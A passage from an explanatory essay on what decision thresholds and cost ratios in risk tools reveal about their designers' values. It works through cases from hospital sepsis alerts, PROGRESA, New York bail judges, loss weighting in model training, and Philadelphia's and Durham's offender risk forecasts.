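The ratios run from 2 to 58 for one model in one hospital, and none of the criteria involves comparing the harm of a missed case with that of a false alarm. The ratios also misdescribe the system because, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, the score isn't calibrated. Lowering the threshold from 0.097 to 0.05 caught 22 more cases over the 15 months and added about 1,460 false alarms, or 66 for each extra case. Lowering it again to 0.04 would have caught 9 more cases and added about 690 false alarms, or 77 for each extra case. The implied ratio at 0.05 is therefore between roughly 66 and 77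 instead of 19, although the small number of cases makes this imprecise. For the last row, the prevalence of 0.38 per cent gives a ratio of about 265.

The clinicians' two targets do express values. They considered it unacceptable to miss more than a fifth of sepsis cases or to raise too many false alarms. But in the test data, any threshold from just above 0.026 to 0.036 would have met both targets, so the targets didn't set a single exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms. The threshold in use missed the first target slightly and met the second easily. Brown and colleagues call alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding because there are too many alerts, one of the biggest problems for any such system, and an earlier alert at the hospital had already failed. It's fair to say that the hospital wanted to catch most cases without losing the nurses' attention. But its stated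 goals don't include a comparison of the two errors, so they don't show that it valued one missed case at 19 false alarms, or at 70.

### Thresholds in clinical guidelines

Researchers sometimes assume that a guideline's threshold balances costs and benefits because they need that assumption for their own calculations. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* (Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues, 2011) compares ways of predicting heart disease and stroke. At the time, British guidelines recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, for people whose ten-year risk was at least 20 per cent. To compare the models, the researchers needed the cost of a year of treatment relative to the value of a year free of disease. They got this figure by assuming that the guideline was rational, so that the benefits of treatment equal its costs at the threshold.

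Rapsomaniki and colleagues concede in the same passage that real guidelines reflect more than this balance, including the burden of disease, the other treatments available and uncertainty about the estimates. They have a good reason for making the assumption anyway. If treatment were nearly free but the threshold stayed high, a model that exaggerated everyone's risk could score higher merely because it led to more treatment. Choosing a cost that matches the threshold prevents this. But because they calculated the cost from the threshold, it isn't independent evidence of what the guideline's writers thought.

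They also offer a second method, in which a budget-holder decides how many people to treat and each model gets whatever threshold produces that number. Two models can then have different thresholds under the same budget, and the difference doesn't reflect anyone's view of how bad each kind of error is.

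## Separating the designer's values from beliefs about outcomes

Even if a manager chose a threshold of 0.20 after careful thought, with a calibrated score and enough investigators, the choice would reflect both the manager's values and beliefs about what investigations do. How bad it is to investigate an honest claimant depends on what happens to the claimant, which is a question of fact, and on how much that matters, which is a question of values.

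### Different values behind the same threshold

Two managers at different agencies use the same fraud tool. Both believe that investigating a fraudulent claim saves £4,000 of public money and that investigating an honest claimant delays their payment. The first manager thinks the delay is two weeks and considers each week without benefits as bad as losing £500 of public money. The second thinks the delay is eight weeks and considers each week as bad as losing £125. Both therefore put the cost of a false positive at £1,000, which gives a cost ratio of 4 and a threshold of 0.20, even though the first manager gives four times as much weight to a week of hardship.

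If *b* is the money the manager expects an investigation of a fraud to save, *h* the expected delay in weeks for an honest claimant, and *v* the amount of public money the manager would give up to spare someone a week's delay, then

$$\frac{1-t}{t} = \frac{b}{h\,v}.$$

Here *b* and *h* are beliefs and *v* is a value. A threshold of 0.20 only shows that *b* is four times *hv*.

The difference between the managers would become visible if they learned the actual delay. Suppose a study finds that it is four weeks. The first manager now puts the cost of a false positive at £2,000 and should raise the threshold to 1/3. The second puts it at £500 and should lower the threshold to 1/9. An observer would learn much more about their values from these changes than from the original threshold of 0.20.

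Beliefs about how much acting helps matter just as much. A third manager agrees with the first about the delay and the hardship, but thinks investigators recover the money in only half of the frauds they examine. This manager therefore expects to save £2,000 per fraud, has a cost ratio of 2 and sets the threshold at 1/3. The first and third managers differ only in how effective they think investigators are, but an observer might conclude that the third is more worried about honest claimants.

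Mistaken beliefs can also make a designer look callous. If the delay is really eight weeks, each false positive does £4,000 of harm by the first manager's own standards, and the threshold ought to be 0.50. The manager has underestimated the delay, which is a different fault from not caring about it. (A manager who never asked how long claimants wait may not have wanted to know, but the threshold can't show that either.)

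### Whom PROGRESA favoured

One way to separate values from beliefs about benefits is to measure the benefits. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) does this for PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997. The programme paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month (about 20 dollars at the time). Families had to send their children to school or take them for regular medical visits, and nearly all of them did.

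Within poor communities, officials ranked households by a poverty score. They first classed each household as poor or not poor by its income per person. They then used a statistical method to approximate that classification from other characteristics, such as the household's structure, language, occupations and housing. Community meetings reviewed the resulting list, which changed the result for a small number of households. The score therefore estimated income poverty, and did not measure how much a household would gain from the money or how much its welfare ought to count.

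Björkegren and colleagues ask what values would justify the resulting ranking. In their model, the value of giving the transfer to household *i* is

$$\Delta S_i = w_i\Big(a + \sum_j b_j\,\Delta v_{ij}\Big).$$

The welfare weight $w_i$ is how much a given benefit to household $i$ counts. $\Delta v_{ij}$ is the transfer's effect on outcome $j$, $b_j$ is the importance of that outcome, and $a$ is the value of providing the transfer regardless of its measured effects. Households with a higher $\Delta S_i$ rank higher, apart from a random error that allows for mistakes. A household can therefore rank high because its welfare counts for more or because it benefits more. The researchers first estimate the benefits, then find the weights that make the actual ranking most likely.

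They could estimate the benefits because administrators had introduced the programme in random order. Of 506 villages, 320 started in the summer of 1998 and the other 186 in 2000. On average, the transfers raised consumption by about 16 per cent and reduced illness among young children by 0.165 sick days per child, but had little effect on school attendance. The gains in consumption were larger for indigenous households. They estimated these effects from 6,784 households and applied them to a ranking of 7,767, all with at least one child under six and another aged 6 to 16.

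The next table compares the ranking with the welfare weights that would justify it. Both columns are in logarithms, so a positive number means higher priority or a greater weight.

| Characteristic | Priority in the ranking | Implied welfare weight |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | 0.606 | −0.174 |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.237 | −0.190 |
| Each additional member | 0.116 | 0.104 |
| Head completed middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 |

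Indigenous households ranked 60.6 log points higher than otherwise similar households, but they also benefited more, so their higher rank is not by itself evidence of favouritism. After Björkegren and colleagues accounted for the larger benefits, the implied welfare weight was −0.174 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.225 to −0.042), meaning that the same benefit counted for about 16 per cent less if it went to an indigenous household. The other weights kept their signs, so the ranking does fit a preference for poorer, larger and less educated households.

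A group can rank higher and still count for less, as an example with invented gains shows. The estimates set *a* to 1 and the weight on log consumption to 6.07. Suppose the transfer raises log consumption by 0.30 in an indigenous household and by 0.05 in another. Leaving out health and schooling, the benefits are 1 + 6.07 × 0.30 = 2.82 and 1 + 6.07 × 0.05 = 1.30. The lower weight on indigenous households reduces the first by 16 per cent to 2.37, which is still well above the second. If all households had counted equally, the gap would have been larger. The researchers calculate that indigenous households' advantage in the actual ranking would then have been 1.987 instead of 0.606.

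What the ranking implies about the officials' values depends on the gains they expected. They selected the first households before the trial had any results. Their ranking fits a strong preference for indigenous households if they thought every household would gain equally, but a slight preference against indigenous households if they somehow foresaw the actual gains. Perhaps they had neither preference, and indigenous households ranked high because they had more of the characteristics that predict a low income. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (VoxDev, 2026), the researchers' summary of the study, says that anyone accusing the policy of ethnic favouritism would be missing part of the picture. It would be just as wrong to accuse the officials of bias against indigenous people based on the estimate of −0.174.

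The estimated weight on indigenous households is also not reliably negative. It becomes positive if the model uses consumption instead of its logarithm, or if the researchers use only which households were eligible instead of the full ranking. The second case matters for anyone studying a threshold, because an outsider often sees only which cases fell on each side of it. In both variants, the weight on indigenous households is still much smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking alone would suggest, so that finding is more reliable than the negative sign.

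### The exclusion restriction

Knowing the benefits isn't enough to find the weights. If welfare weights could depend on every characteristic that affects benefits, the weights alone could explain the whole ranking, with the importance of every outcome set to zero. Björkegren and colleagues therefore assume that some characteristics affect how much a household benefits but not how much its welfare counts, which is called an exclusion restriction. For these characteristics, they use details of the household's make-up, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 or men aged 55 and over.

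Two households can have the same income, size, education and so on, but a different mix of adults, so that one can expect to gain more from the transfer. By assumption, their welfare counts equally. If the household with more to gain tends to rank higher, the ranking fits a policy that values those gains. The strength of this tendency gives the importance of each outcome, and the welfare weights must then account for the rest of the ranking.

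The assumption can fail if the excluded details are signs of something the officials did care about. Björkegren and colleagues imagine a policymaker who wants to help needy households and doesn't mind what they do with the money. If needier households spend more of it on food, and the model has no measure of need, an analyst using the method could infer that the policymaker values everyone equally and wants people to eat more. Something similar may have happened with PROGRESA. The score used household structure to predict poverty, so the households it identified as poor may also have been those whose consumption rose most. The large weight on consumption would then be a by-product of predicting poverty. An analyst who doubts the assumption can instead fix some of the values, for example by supposing that all households count equally, and solve for the others.

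The researchers give several reasons why the implied preferences may differ from the real ones. The model may omit an important characteristic, so that a racially biased policy appears to favour a certain level of income. The policymaker may have held different beliefs about the benefits. The policy may be a compromise among people who disagreed. A designer who expects people to misreport a characteristic may also give it more or less weight than it deserves, which could easily happen with a tool for detecting benefit fraud.

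In a 2023 survey, 429 Mexican residents said which households should have priority and how much different outcomes should matter. Their median answers gave indigenous households a welfare weight of 0.065, close to the 0.062 implied by a revised score that the government introduced in 2003. VoxDev presents the gap between the residents' view and the −0.174 implied by the original score as a mismatch that officials could correct. The survey is useful for deciding what such a policy should do, but it is weak evidence of what officials wanted in the 1990s. A record from that time of which households they expected to gain most would be better evidence.

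### Why choices alone can't separate beliefs from values

The difficulty is general, and economists have known about it since the early days of decision theory. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives a short proof that the same choices always fit many combinations of beliefs and values. For the fraud tool, suppose a manager believes a claim has probability *p* of being fraudulent. Pick any other probability *q* between 0 and 1, multiply the cost of a false negative by *p*/*q*, and multiply the cost of a false positive by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). The expected cost of paying the claim is now

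$$q \times \frac{p}{q}\,C_{FN} = p\,C_{FN},$$

which is what it was before, and the expected cost of investigating is unchanged for the same reason.

With *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.5 and costs of 4 and 1, both new costs are 1.6. One manager might think a fifth of borderline claims are fraudulent and a missed fraud is four times as bad as a needless investigation. Another might think half are fraudulent and the two errors are equally bad. They will therefore choose the same threshold. If the second manager believes the odds of fraud are four times as high as the first does at every score, they will agree about every claim, and we could not tell them apart from their decisions, however many we observed.

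In Tsakas's main example, a man is paralysed by an illness from which he may recover. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs 10,000 dollars and pays 100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 10 per cent chance of staying paralysed. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. If money would be worth twice as much to her then, she must think the chance is about 18 per cent. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory, admitted to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious but was willing to live with it until someone found a better approach.

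Tsakas solves this by collecting choices about a different question. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial with a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo, and his wife doesn't know which he got. Once his health is settled, she has no reason to care which it was. Her bets on that question, which pay out only if he recovers or only if he doesn't, therefore reveal her beliefs regardless of how much she values money in each case.

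Suppose her bets show that she would put the chance that he took the drug at 60 per cent if he recovered and 20 per cent if he didn't. If *r* is her overall probability that he recovers, then 0.6*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*) must equal 0.5, so *r* is 0.75. She therefore gives him a 60 per cent chance of recovering on the placebo, which is what she would have believed without the trial. The method replaces the assumption that she values money equally whatever happens with a more plausible one, that she doesn't care which pill he took. It also works only if the person is available to make bets, and the manager who set a threshold years ago may not be.

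Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves a related result for decisions about many people. If a decision maker's preferences may depend on every recorded characteristic, almost any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate beliefs. To find mistakes, a researcher has to assume, as Björkegren and colleagues do, that some characteristics don't affect preferences.

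### Inferring both goals and rationality

So far, we have assumed that the managers chose sensibly given their beliefs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a goal and a "planner", which turns the goal into behaviour and includes the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the goal and the planner.

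Their first theorem is that any goal fits any behaviour, because for every goal there is a possible planner that would produce the observed behaviour. A manager who sets the threshold at 0.20 may want to minimise harm, with a cost ratio of 4, and be good at it. The manager may instead want to maximise that harm but always pick the least harmful option, or may have no goal and set every threshold at 0.20 out of habit. Watching the manager for longer doesn't help, since the theorem holds even if the observer knows what the manager would do in every situation.

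Armstrong and Mindermann find that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the odd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. Reversing both takes only a few extra instructions, so a manager who tries to cause harm and fails is about as simple as one who tries to prevent it and succeeds. Some of the simplest explanations are empty, such as a person with no goals whose planner just lists what they do. A realistic account has to contain more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price someone will pay and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so simplicity counts against it. This last step is less certain than the theorem, because the argument for it is mostly informal and the whole approach depends on choosing a reasonable programming language.

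Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless, noting that people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Laidlaw and Russell's proof that an observer can recover a cost ratio relies on one such assumption, that the decider minimises expected loss.

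It is safe to assume that a benefits manager is not trying to maximise harm, but it is harder to say how much ordinary error to allow for. The same threshold could come from a manager who does not care about claimants' distress or from one who tends to overlook harms that never appear in a report. Written records can help. Writing minutes is also behaviour that has to be interpreted, but this requires assuming that people mostly write what they think, which is much easier to accept than assuming that they choose perfectly.

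### Judges whose mistakes look like preferences

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) shows what a researcher can learn by adding assumptions and data. It examines 243,118 cases heard between 2008 and 2013 by the 25 New York City bail judges with the most cases. Judges there decide whether to detain defendants before trial, and during the study period they were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. A false positive is detaining someone who would have appeared, and a false negative is releasing someone who does not appear.

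In one version of the analysis, the researchers let a judge's cost ratio depend on a defendant's race and on whether the defendant is over 25. They assume that other recorded facts, such as previous arrests, affect only the judge's estimate of the risk. A judge with accurate beliefs should then have a single threshold for defendants of the same race and age group. If some group of these defendants who were released misses court at a higher rate than some group who were detained possibly could, no cost ratio can explain the judge's decisions. The test allows for the judge knowing things that aren't in the data, as long as they affect only the estimate of the risk.

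Nobody can observe whether detained defendants would have appeared, but the city assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so the lenient judges' cases provide some evidence about the defendants whom strict judges detain. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 out of 100 defendants and 10 of them fail to appear, while a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 similar defendants and 18 fail to appear. Even if all 10 people whom the lenient judge detained would have failed to appear, at most 28 out of 100 would fail to appear if everyone were released. Since 10 of the people whom the strict judge released failed to appear, at most 18 of the 30 whom that judge detained, or 60 per cent, would have done so.

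After correcting for the number of tests, Rambachan and Ludwig find that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. The published version of the theoretical paper, Rambachan (2024), gives the same figure. The figure rises to 32 per cent if preferences may depend on race and on whether the charge is a felony. Without the correction, 48 per cent of judges fail the first version of the test. The median judge in this group made mistakes in at least 31 per cent of decisions.

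The judges reacted too little to differences in risk, treating very low-risk and very high-risk defendants as more alike than they were. All the largest inconsistencies involved defendants at these extremes. Among medium-risk defendants, every judge's decisions were consistent with accurate beliefs.

Rambachan shows how such mistakes pass for preferences. The threshold that an observer would calculate from the true risks is a "reweighted" one, which depends on the judge's mistaken beliefs as well as the judge's values. In terms of cost ratios,

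$$\text{apparent cost ratio} = \delta \times \frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}},$$

where δ is the odds that the judge believes divided by the true odds. For the manager who trusted the supplier's manual, δ was 4.75, which made a ratio of 4 look like 19.

Suppose a judge considers a missed court date twice as bad as a needless detention for every defendant, but overestimates the odds of a missed court date by a factor of two for low-risk defendants and underestimates them by the same factor for high-risk defendants. The apparent ratio of the two harms will be 4 for low-risk defendants and 1 for high-risk defendants. An observer who assumed the judge's beliefs were accurate would conclude that the judge was especially severe with low-risk defendants.

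The exclusion restriction lets a researcher attribute the difference between the two groups to mistakes, but it doesn't help detect a mistake that affects both groups equally. A judge who doubles everyone's odds of missing court makes the same decisions as one who estimates the odds correctly but cares twice as much about missed court dates. The fraud tool has one threshold for all claims and no second one to compare it with, so a researcher can't use this method to tell whether its manager misjudged the risk.

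The findings about judges also depend on what the data leave out. *Rambachan and Ludwig* acknowledge that a defendant's family circumstances, for example, might affect both the risk and how bad the judge thinks detention would be, in which case the judge might not be making a mistake. For *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), researchers looked up a sample of bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, that had seemed impossible to explain. Every one involved an error in the records, charges from outside the county or case details missing from the dataset. Some of these would only have changed the judge's estimate of the risk, which the New York test allows for, but others may have changed what the judge thought was fair.

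### Radiologists with different levels of skill

Differences in skill can look like differences in values even when nobody has mistaken beliefs. Radiologists vary widely in how often they diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*, people often attribute such variation to preferences, which leads to calls for standard rules. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) estimates that skill can explain 39 per cent of the variation in diagnoses. In its model, radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, so those who are less able to tell which patients have pneumonia do best to diagnose it on weaker signs.

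As an extreme example, suppose 20 out of 100 patients have pneumonia, and two radiologists both think a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so they should diagnose anyone with at least a 10 per cent chance of having it. One can read the X-rays perfectly and diagnoses 20 patients. The other can't read them at all, has to treat every patient as having a 20 per cent chance, and diagnoses all 100. They have the same values and differ only in skill. Chan and colleagues find that policies to improve skill work better than uniform guidelines, which would have the second radiologist diagnose fewer patients without making it easier to tell which ones have pneumonia.

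Poor information pushes people towards whatever is best for the average case, which can mean taking no action. In the invented set of 10,000 claims, 6.9 per cent are fraudulent. If the agency's software couldn't tell the claims apart, each would have that same chance of being fraudulent, and a manager with a cost ratio of 4 would investigate nobody. With the fraud tool, the same manager would investigate 1,000 claimants, 570 of them honest.

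## Comparing the designer's written objective with what the trained system does

Some designers write down their cost ratio before they build anything, which removes much of the guesswork about what they wanted. A benefits manager might record in meeting minutes that a missed fraud is four times as bad as a needless investigation. The ratio then passes through four stages before it affects a claimant. Developers put it into the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The model learns a score from past cases. Someone sets a threshold on the score, and investigators act on the resulting flags or ignore them. The ratio can change at any of these stages, even if nobody changes their view of how bad each error is.

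### Costs in the training loss

Developers often build a cost ratio into training by giving positives more weight than negatives. Suppose a case has a true probability *q* of being positive and the model gives it a score *s*. Under the logistic loss, which is the usual choice, the model incurs a loss of −log *s* if the case turns out positive and −log(1 − *s*) if it turns out negative. If developers multiply the loss on positives by a weight *w*, the expected loss is

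$$-w\,q\log s-(1-q)\log(1-s).$$

This is lowest when *wq*/*s* equals (1 − *q*)/(1 − *s*), so an ideal learner's score is

$$s=\frac{wq}{wq+1-q}.$$

With equal weights, *w* is 1 and the score is *q*. If positives have 99 times the weight of negatives, the score is 99*q*/(99*q* + 1 − *q*), which reaches 0.5 when *q* is 0.01. A system with this weight and a threshold of 0.5 therefore acts on anyone with at least a 1 per cent chance of being positive, so its implied cost ratio is 99. An observer who saw only the threshold would calculate a ratio of 1 and conclude that the designer thought the two errors equally bad.

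For an ideal learner, the implied ratio is *w*(1 − *t*)/*t*, so an auditor needs both the weight and the threshold to infer it. With a weight of 99, a threshold of 0.99 gives a ratio of 1. A threshold of 0.01, which seems the obvious choice for a designer whose ratio is 99, gives 9,801 because the weight already accounts for that ratio.

The fraud agency could easily make this mistake. Suppose its developers follow the minutes and give frauds four times the weight of honest claims, planning to use a threshold of 0.5. A manager who doesn't know about the weight then applies the usual formula and sets the threshold at 0.20. The table shows what happens to the ratio, using invented figures.

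| Where the auditor looks | What the auditor finds | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | A missed fraud is four times as bad as a needless investigation | 4 |
| Training code | A weight of 4 on frauds and a planned threshold of 0.5 | 4 |
| Settings file | A threshold of 0.20, at which an ideal learner's claims would be 5.9 per cent fraudulent | 16 |
| Outcomes | 10 per cent of the claims scored 0.20 are fraudulent | 9 |
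| Case files | Investigators ignore scores below 0.50, where 25 per cent of claims are fraudulent | 3 |

The last figure is close to the 4 in the minutes only because the later changes happened to offset the manager's mistake.

Double counting may also explain part of Washton and Toma's results on opioid misuse. They used a cost ratio of 3 in training. If that ratio worked as a weight on positives, people whom an ideal learner scored from 0.33 to 0.50 would have an event rate between 14 and 25 per cent. The actual rate was about 25 per cent, so the weight could account for most of the difference between the scores and the true risks.

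An auditor who finds no weights in the loss function should also check whether the training data were resampled, by comparing the share of frauds in them with the share in the agency's original records. Copying every fraud three more times into the training data has much the same effect as a weight of 4 but does not change the loss function. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compares resampling with three other ways of making a classifier take into account how serious each kind of error is: moving the threshold, weighting the loss and adjusting for different base rates.

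### Weights that correct an imbalance

Developers sometimes give a class more weight in the training code because it is much rarer than the other and they worry that the model will otherwise learn to ignore it. The weight may therefore have nothing to do with how bad each error is. Autor and colleagues note that a weight of 99 on pneumonia could reflect the importance of not missing it, an attempt to correct the imbalance between classes, or both. In one set of chest X-rays they cite, about 1 per cent of the training cases showed pneumonia, so a weight of 99 would make the positives count for about as much in total as the negatives.

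With that weight, a threshold of 0.5 means acting on anyone whose probability is at least the prevalence. Maximising Youden's index gives the same rule, and the rule is just as weak as evidence of values here, because the developer may have thought only about getting the model to train properly.

An auditor can compare the weight with the number of negatives per positive in the training data. If the two match, the weight was probably a correction for imbalance, although the designer could also have chosen it to reflect a judgement about harm. In the X-ray data that Autor and colleagues used for their own experiments, only 0.3 per cent of cases showed pneumonia, so a balancing weight would have been about 330 rather than 99. A weight that changes at retraining whenever the share of positives changes is also probably a correction, because a judgement about harm should stay the same until someone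 revises it.

### Training on the stated costs can work against them

Even a designer who intends the weight of 99 to express harm may get a worse system by training with it. Autor and colleagues tested this by training each model once with the weight of 99 in the loss and once with equal weights, afterwards converting the scores from the equal-weight version with the formula for *s* given above. They then judged both versions by the weighted loss on new images, the same measure that the first version was trained on.

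The experiments used neural networks to find diseases in chest X-rays. They used vision transformers, a newer type of model, to classify photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images. Training was repeated five times for each condition or object. The table shows the average weighted loss, where lower is better.

| Class given 99 times the weight | Trained with the weight | Adjusted afterwards | Reduction in loss |
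|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration of the lung | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

Adjusting afterwards did better on average in every case. For every class except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of the model trained with the weight. The final classifications improved less than the scores, since many changes in a score don't move it across the decision threshold. When a correct call on the emphasised class counted 99 times as much as any other, the value of the decisions rose by about 6 per cent for pneumonia and 2 per cent for collapsed lungs, but didn't change on average for enlarged hearts or infiltration.

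Autor and colleagues explain the result as a problem of incentives. Training has to teach a model to tell cases apart and to choose an output based on those distinctions. The weight is right for the second task but can weaken the incentive to learn the first. Suppose that extracting more information from an X-ray would raise the estimated chance of pneumonia from 20 to 60 per cent. With equal weights, the best output rises from 0.20 to 0.60. With a weight of 99, it rises only from 0.96 to 0.99, so the model gains little from learning the difference. In the extreme case where only pneumonia cases count, the best output is 1 for everyone, and the model gains nothing from using the images.

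The experimental result is better supported than this explanation. By the paper's calculations, weighting strengthens the incentive at extreme probabilities, so it might help in some problems. Autor and colleagues also consider the standard statistical result that unweighted estimates are often more precise. They argue against this explanation because it implies that unweighted training would be better even without the later adjustment, and it wasn't. But scores not adjusted for the costs would do badly on a weighted test however precise they were. A weight of 99 makes training depend heavily on a small number of images, and the extra noise could explain at least part of the difference.

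The training code doesn't reliably show how much its author cared about missed cases. One hospital might train with a weight of 99 and a threshold of 0.5, while another trains with equal weights and a threshold of 0.01. Both have an implied ratio of 99 if their models learn well, and in these experiments the second hospital's method performed better at that ratio. Someone who compared only their loss functions would wrongly conclude that the second hospital treated a missed pneumonia as no worse than a false alarm.

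### Whether the score reflects the weight

An auditor can check whether a model has learned what its weighted loss rewarded by converting its scores back to probabilities. For a weight *w* on positives, the conversion is

$$q=\frac{s/w}{s/w+1-s}.$$

If the converted scores match the event rates, the model behaves according to the weights it was trained on. Autor and colleagues call such a model "loss-calibrated". With a weight of 99, about 1 per cent of cases scored 0.5 should be positive. If the auditor finds that 3 per cent are, the system's implied ratio at a threshold of 0.5 is 97/3, or about 32, despite the 99 in the training code.

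Someone who expected the score to be a probability would think it was seriously faulty if only 1 per cent of cases scored 0.5 were positive. A second team might then recalibrate the score, unaware that the weight was deliberate. If it left the threshold at 0.5, the implied ratio would fall from 99:1 to 1:1. The auditor therefore needs a list of every step between the model's raw output and the number that the system compares with the threshold, with the date of each change.

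### A recorded ratio of ten to one

Philadelphia's probation and parole department recorded a cost ratio before it had a working system. The department supervised about 50,000 people, and most of its officers had 150 to 200 cases each, too many for close supervision. It asked researchers to forecast which people would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years, so that a special unit could concentrate on them. In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) describe obtaining the ratio through several conversations with officials. The officials considered failing to identify a future murderer a very serious error. False positives troubled them much less, because they mainly meant providing extra services that might be a good idea anyway. "When pushed to quantify such judgements", the officials generally agreed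 on a ratio of about 10 to 1.

Berk and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. They built in the officials' target ratio of false positives to false negatives by controlling how many people with and without murder charges went into the sample for each tree. The random forest flagged 1,901 of the 30,000 people, while a logistic regression that weighted both kinds of error equally flagged only two. Of those the forest flagged, 137 were later charged and 1,764 were false positives. It also produced 185 false negatives, for a ratio of about 9.5 to 1, which the researchers describe as very close to the target.

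But a ratio of error counts doesn't measure how much worse one error is than the other. If a missed murderer is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the forecasts' errors add up to 1,764 + 10 × 185 = 3,614 units of harm, where one false alarm is one unit. Flagging nobody would miss all 322 people who were charged, which adds up to 3,220 units. On the separate test data, the totals are 4,173 units for the forecasts and 3,450 for flagging nobody. By the officials' own 10-to-1 figure, the department would have done better to flag fewer people.

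The forecasts flagged almost 13 people who were not charged for each one who was. Flagging the whole group makes sense only if a missed murderer is at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm, or 15 times using the test data. People near the cutoff were probably less likely to be charged than the average person in the group, so the ratio implied by the cutoff is probably higher. Wheeler does the same kind of calculation for another set of risk scores in *How wide to make the net in actuarial tools?* and finds that acting on the top 1,000 requires a ratio of at least 32. Wheeler adds that one also has to guess how well the intervention works. If close supervision prevented only half of the murders, an official who considered a murder 10 times as bad as a false alarm should use a ratio of 5.

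Undetected crimes complicate the comparison in the other direction. Berk and colleagues say that fewer than half of Philadelphia's murders appeared to lead to an arrest. Suppose the true number of offenders was twice the number charged, and the forecasts were equally good at identifying those the police never caught. Weighted errors would then total 5,327 units with flagging and 6,440 with nobody flagged, so the forecasts would be worthwhile at the officials' ratio after all. To know whether they were, we would need an estimate of unsolved crimes as well as the recorded ratio and the error counts.

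It is also possible that the officials were thinking about counts all along. An article from the US Office of Justice Programs about forecasting in Philadelphia describes agency officials, rather than statisticians, agreeing in advance on levels of false positives and false negatives, and calls this balance the "cost ratio". An official who says "10 to 1" may mean that one missed murder is as bad as ten false alarms, or that ten false alarms for every missed murder is acceptable. The random forest nearly satisfied the second statement. An auditor who finds such a figure in a project file should find out which question the officials were answering.

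### Durham's harm assessment tool

Durham Constabulary, a police force in northern England, adopted a similar method for people under arrest. Its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) was meant to help custody officers decide what to do with suspects. It forecast whether a suspect would commit a serious offence within two years (high risk), only less serious offences (moderate risk) or none (low risk). According to *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018), a moderate forecast made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that offered an alternative to prosecution.

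HART had no numerical threshold to put into the formula. Each of its 509 decision trees voted for one of the three categories, and the category with the most votes became the forecast. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, reports one suspect who received 115 votes for high risk, 196 for moderate and 198 for low, and so was classified as low risk. The force's priorities affected the forecasts through the cost ratios it chose when building the model.

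The designers said clearly which error they most wanted to avoid. In the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, Urwin, then the force's head of criminal justice, describes the worst error as forecasting low risk for someone who turns out to be high risk. One of HART's builders says in the same article that it is 98 per cent accurate at avoiding this error. That figure is based on the suspects HART forecast as low risk, 2.4 per cent of whom had a high-risk outcome. But only 12 per cent of all suspects had such an outcome, so labelling people low risk at random would have avoided this error 88 per cent of the time.

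Urwin tested the finished model on 14,882 custody events from 2013, which makes it possible to see what happened to the balance of errors when the designers' priorities and the model both stayed the same:

| | Data used to build HART | 2013 data |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast high, actually low | 1.80% | 2.23% |
| Forecast low, actually high | 0.82% | 0.73% |
| Ratio of these two errors | 2.2 | 3.1 |
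| All wrong high-risk forecasts, divided by all missed high-risk suspects | 2.8 | 2.2 |

HART became more cautious by the first ratio, which is how Urwin describes the change, but less cautious by the second. The model's rules had not changed, so both ratios must have moved because the two sets of data differed. One difference is that the first set was used to build the model. Urwin's thesis calls ratios like these "cost ratios", but neither measures how bad the force considered each error to be.

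Which error is worse also depends on what officers do with each forecast. In the 2013 data, HART forecast low risk for about 6 per cent of the suspects who turned out to be high risk, and moderate risk for 41 per cent, up from 20 per cent in the data used to build it. Urwin treats the moderate forecasts as the less serious error because they are only one category off. But a moderate forecast could make a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, while a low one did not. If the force was mainly worried about diverting dangerous people from prosecution, the moderate forecasts might have been the worse error. An auditor should therefore check what each forecast leads to before accepting a designer's ranking of the errors.

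The outcomes need checking too, because "actually high risk" could mean an arrest for a serious offence that never led to a conviction. Urwin looked closely at three of the 108 suspects whom HART had wrongly forecast as low risk. Two of their later arrests ended with no further action, and the third suspect was tried and acquitted. These three cases, one of them chosen deliberately, are weak evidence about the other 105.

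### People who override the system

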